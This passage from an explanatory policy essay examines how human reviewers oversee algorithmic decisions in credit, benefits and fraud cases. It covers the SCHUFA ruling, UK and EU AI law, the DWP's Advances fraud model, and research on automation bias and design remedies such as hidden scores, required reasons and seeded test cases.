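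In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to credit scores. The German credit agency SCHUFA had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

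Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends partly on how people use it. The phrase "draws strongly" could describe staff who never open a file or staff who read every file and find that the scores are good. A low override rate is ambiguous in the same way.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on this took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. But the Act allows more automated decisions than before. Unless a decision uses sensitive data such as health records, an organisation can generally make it without a human if it tells the person, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. A claimant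 might then get a human reviewer only after challenging a refusal, which few people do.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the reviewer's task more directly. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output and disregard or reverse it. The design must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

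These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. It does not include content moderation, and its entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, will therefore protect many benefit claimants but few card customers or social media users. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints, though this applies after the original removal.

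### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, co-author of the loan and bail experiments described earlier, examined 41 policies requiring human oversight and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight assigned to them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check helps agencies justify faulty algorithms and shifts responsibility to frontline staff. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that tests support the proposed form of oversight, and then to give the public a say before using the algorithm.

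The child protection studies are the best evidence against the first part of Green's argument. Workers in Allegheny often recognised when a score was badly wrong, and teams in Colorado chose better among families with similar scores. Both groups had information that the software lacked, several minutes per case and colleagues to consult. If Green means that people in general cannot oversee an algorithm, his claim is too broad.

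This reply does not refute his proposal about who should provide the evidence. An agency cannot assume that its benefits staff will do what Allegheny's workers did, especially if those staff see only the data behind the flag. Swedish caseworkers also had discretion and spoke with the jobseeker, but on average they matched programme places to need slightly worse than the algorithm would have.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that existing research does not give a concrete answer on which oversight techniques suit benefits work. But they also state that human oversight, though no panacea, improves outcomes and reduces harm. For this they cite Green's paper, which argues nearly the opposite.

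Completing an assessment may not provide the missing evidence. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, a tool that applies benefits law to help caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible. The city had completed a fundamental rights assessment. When asked which measures of error it used, the city had answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without that number, nobody can tell how many mistakes the caseworkers should be catching.

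### Hiding the score from British caseworkers

DWP withholds a fraud algorithm's risk scores from caseworkers and sends them a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases, according to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*. Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and the law, and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating the algorithm in 2021, fearing that it was targeting disabled people. They ended their case after DWP explained its safeguards.

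Hiding the score from a caseworker prevents one kind of automation bias, because she cannot defer to it. She also cannot follow it more readily when a claimant has a foreign name, and her manager has little reason to blame her if her decision contradicts it.

An employee may still treat the referral itself as a warning. DWP does not tell employees that the model referred a request, but they may know that other requests go through without review. The low-scoring cases help only if there are enough of them. If a queue contains 950 flagged requests and 50 random ones, an employee who assumes that the model flagged every request will be right 95% of the time. DWP does not publish the actual proportions.

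Hiding the score also doesn't change who gets reviewed. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 honest requests, and the model refers 1% of the first group's and 2.27% of the second's for review. If employees treat both groups identically and wrongly refuse 15% of the honest requests they see, they will refuse 15 people in the first group and 34 in the second. The second group will also have 227 people waiting for a review, compared with 100 in the first.

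In DWP's own assessment, the Advances model referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals. Employees refused about the same share of referred requests from each group. Fraud might have been more common among requests in the non-UK group, which could include fraudsters using false details. Or employees and the model might have mistaken the same innocent details, such as an unusual address history, for signs of fraud. Hiding the score cannot show which explanation is right.

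The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model in August, after DWP showed it that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). But a model can refer people of one nationality more often without using nationality, just as the Colorado model would have selected more Hispanic children without using ethnicity.

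Foxglove concluded that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review, and therefore does not cause disabled people to be unfairly targeted for investigation. The first claim is reasonable if it means that the score does not sway the caseworker. The second does not follow, because the score still helps determine whose case the caseworker opens.

Hiding the score also has a drawback, because analysts in the larger of the two card-fraud experiments blocked fewer honest orders when they could see it. DWP's employees cannot use the score in this way, and they receive no checkable reasons for a referral.

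### Whether the documents describe the same system

Foxglove does not name the algorithm it investigated, but the evidence points to the Advances model. DWP's record of that model describes the same two safeguards, and in July 2025 DWP said it was the only machine learning model it had deployed at scale. According to a May 2025 update to Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People's *Help us fight the DWP’s secret benefits algorithm* (2021), the algorithm looks for fraud among people claiming Universal Credit.

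The two accounts probably concern the same model, but the published documents do not prove it. Foxglove describes a score for each person claiming a benefit, whereas the Advances model scores only requests for an advance. The campaigners originally targeted a system called the General Matching Service, according to Local Government Lawyer's *DWP faces legal action over use of algorithm*. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that DWP had also piloted similar models for other risks, including undeclared partners and savings. One of those pilots could have had the same safeguards.

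If they do, DWP's figures are somewhat reassuring about the original complaint. The model referred claimants who had reported an illness at 0.37 times the rate of those who had not. DWP warns that reporting an illness is not the same as being legally disabled, and it had too little data to test for disability itself.

DWP's documents are also inconsistent about how much a human decides. Its public record states that a human makes all payment decisions, but it also compares flagged requests with requests "approved automatically". Humans do review flagged requests and the random sample. Most other requests apparently never reach a reviewer, which does not harm honest claimants.

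### What the model has saved

The 2026 reporting on costs concerns the Advances model and draws on a letter to MPs from Schofield, DWP's most senior official. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. Employees had rejected around 7,000 requests that it flagged. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, asked whether the savings exceeded the cost of the tool, and DWP did not answer.

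The small saving is compatible with DWP's claim that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample. If the model referred 1% of requests, and fraud were 2.9 times as common among those as among all requests, it would catch only 2.9% of the fraud. DWP withholds the percentage of requests that the model refers.

The figure of 2.9 is hard to reconcile with DWP's description of the sample as half high-risk and half low-risk requests. If employees refused 30% of high-risk requests, they would refuse at least 15% of the combined sample, even if they approved every low-risk request. The model could then look at most about twice as effective. DWP may have reweighted the sample to resemble all requests, but it does not say so in its assessment.

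DWP also credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud, which it estimates at £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap, and Schofield told MPs that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure the fraud precisely. The direct saving is therefore better supported than any wider effect. DWP sent MPs a later effectiveness assessment with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July.

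In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year and how many of those referrals staff had upheld. The minister replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is consistent with the Advances model, which refers requests for a check before payment, but the minister gave no figures.

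DWP is now testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for a fuller examination called Targeted Case Review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes DWP's promise that staff will always make the decisions, but the promise doesn't specify whether they will see a score. Research by the Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21% of these reviews identify a payment error, so about four in five of the people reviewed are being paid correctly.

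### Judging the case before seeing the flag

Reviewers can benefit from a score without using it as their starting point if they record their own judgement first. Douglas County's teams did something similar when they discussed a report before opening the score, although nobody randomised the order.

Experiments on whether people should see an AI's suggestion before or after making their own judgement have mostly used participants who do not review cases for a living. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had participants judge defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong help reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before giving their own judgement. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 online participants different versions of a task. One version asked for an answer before revealing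 the AI's suggestion, while others made people wait for it or click to see it. Together, these versions reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced this reliance most.

In the closest test on professionals, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022, *Who Goes First?*) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to use an AI tool to identify problems in X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Contrary to a common objection, recording an answer first did not make the task take longer.

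If having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's assessment reduces agreement with correct and incorrect flags equally, its value depends on how many flags are correct. Suppose it lowers agreement by ten percentage points across 1,000 flags. When 25% of the flags are correct, reviewers confirm 75 fewer incorrect flags and miss 25 more violations. When 90% are correct, they confirm only 10 fewer incorrect flags and miss 90 more violations. In the second case, the change does more harm than good even if a wrongful sanction is four times as bad as a missed violation.

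When a queue contains only flagged cases, the reviewer knows before she opens a file that the software flagged it. Having her judge the case before she sees the software's output can then hide the size of the score or the reasons for it, but not the flag. To hide the flag, the agency would have to mix in unflagged cases, as DWP does.

### Requiring reasons

Asking reviewers to justify their decisions might make them read more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students on a simulated flying task. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the automation had not reported, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions, than the other students.

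The effect of requiring a justification depends on who will read it. Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) found that people think most self-critically when they know in advance that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision, and whose views they don't know. If they know what answer the audience wants, they tend to give it.

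When reviewers must give reasons only for rejecting the software's recommendations, they can infer that their managers expect them to accept most of them. The campaign group Privacy International reported in 2024 that the Home Office had such a rule for Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, a tool that recommends action on migrants' cases. According to documents the group obtained, officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. The Home Office says that a person reviews every recommendation. One of de Troya and colleagues' workshop participants similarly suggested that caseworkers using Avola might, when short of time, avoid disagreements that they would have to justify to quality-assurance staff. The researchers did not observe caseworkers to see whether this happens.

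The time needed to write reasons could by itself limit overrides. Suppose a reviewer has seven hours for 60 flags, takes five minutes to read each file and needs ten minutes to write a reason for an override. Reading takes five hours, which leaves time for 12 overrides. If 25 of the flags are wrong, she has to confirm 13 of them, skip some reading or miss her target. A two-minute note on every case would take the same two hours and would not favour either decision.

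Staff in Allegheny County and Sweden sometimes overrode the software even though some overrides required a recorded reason. Neither case shows how many more overrides there would have been without the requirement. An agency could test the requirement's effect by randomly assigning reviewers to give reasons for overrides only, for every decision or for none, then comparing their errors. None of the evidence here comes from such a test on working reviewers.

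Agencies have good reason to collect explanations for overrides, because these can reveal faults in the software. They could get the same information about confirmations by asking reviewers to explain a random sample of them, including what evidence they found apart from the flag.

### Adding a second reviewer

When a high-risk system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the AI Act requires two people to confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The Act has no such rule for benefits decisions.

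Adding a second person does not necessarily help. In another flying experiment with students, *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions and to miss problems that the automation had failed to report. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found much the same with professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001).

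The student experiment also tested training about automation bias, which is close to the awareness that Article 14 requires. The training reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed but not the number of unreported problems they missed. Following wrong instructions is the important error for staff who see only flagged cases, so this result is modestly encouraging, although the students were not working through a long queue.

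Colorado's teams were real reviewers who did well with a score, but Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score, not whether people worked in teams, so their trial can't show whether the same workers would have done worse alone. Team discussion also takes a lot of staff time. At Douglas County's pace of 12 minutes per report, a team of five uses an hour of staff time on each case. An agency could reserve team discussion for cases where two reviewers disagree after judging separately. A second reviewer who can see the flag and the first reviewer's answer may simply repeat them.

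### Adding cases with known answers

Airport security software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and shows screeners afterwards whether they noticed them. A benefits agency could similarly mix old claims into reviewers' work, if it had since established the facts and removed the claimants' names. Some of these claims would carry a wrong flag. The agency could then measure how often reviewers correct wrong flags, without having to wait for appeals, and no claimant would lose money if a reviewer missed one.

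Seeding could also make wrong flags less rare. If 30 of a moderator's 1,000 flagged posts are harmless, adding 100 harmless ones raises the share from 3% to about 12%. The low-prevalence experiments suggest the moderator would be more likely to notice them, though participants in those experiments were searching images.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Some experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the software could fail. Those who had experienced failures checked its later advice more thoroughly, but some people still checked too little. This was a small laboratory study of training, so it does not show whether seeded cases keep benefits staff alert month after month.

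An agency would need many seeded cases to judge an individual reviewer. If she wrongly confirms 6 out of 20, her true error rate could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. With 60 out of 200, the range narrows to between 24% and 37%, but at ten minutes per case, she would need more than 30 hours to review them. Pooling results across a team would take less of each reviewer's time. The agency would also have to include difficult cases. Cases whose facts are easiest to establish are probably also the easiest to judge, so using only those would make reviewers look better than they are on the rest of the queue.
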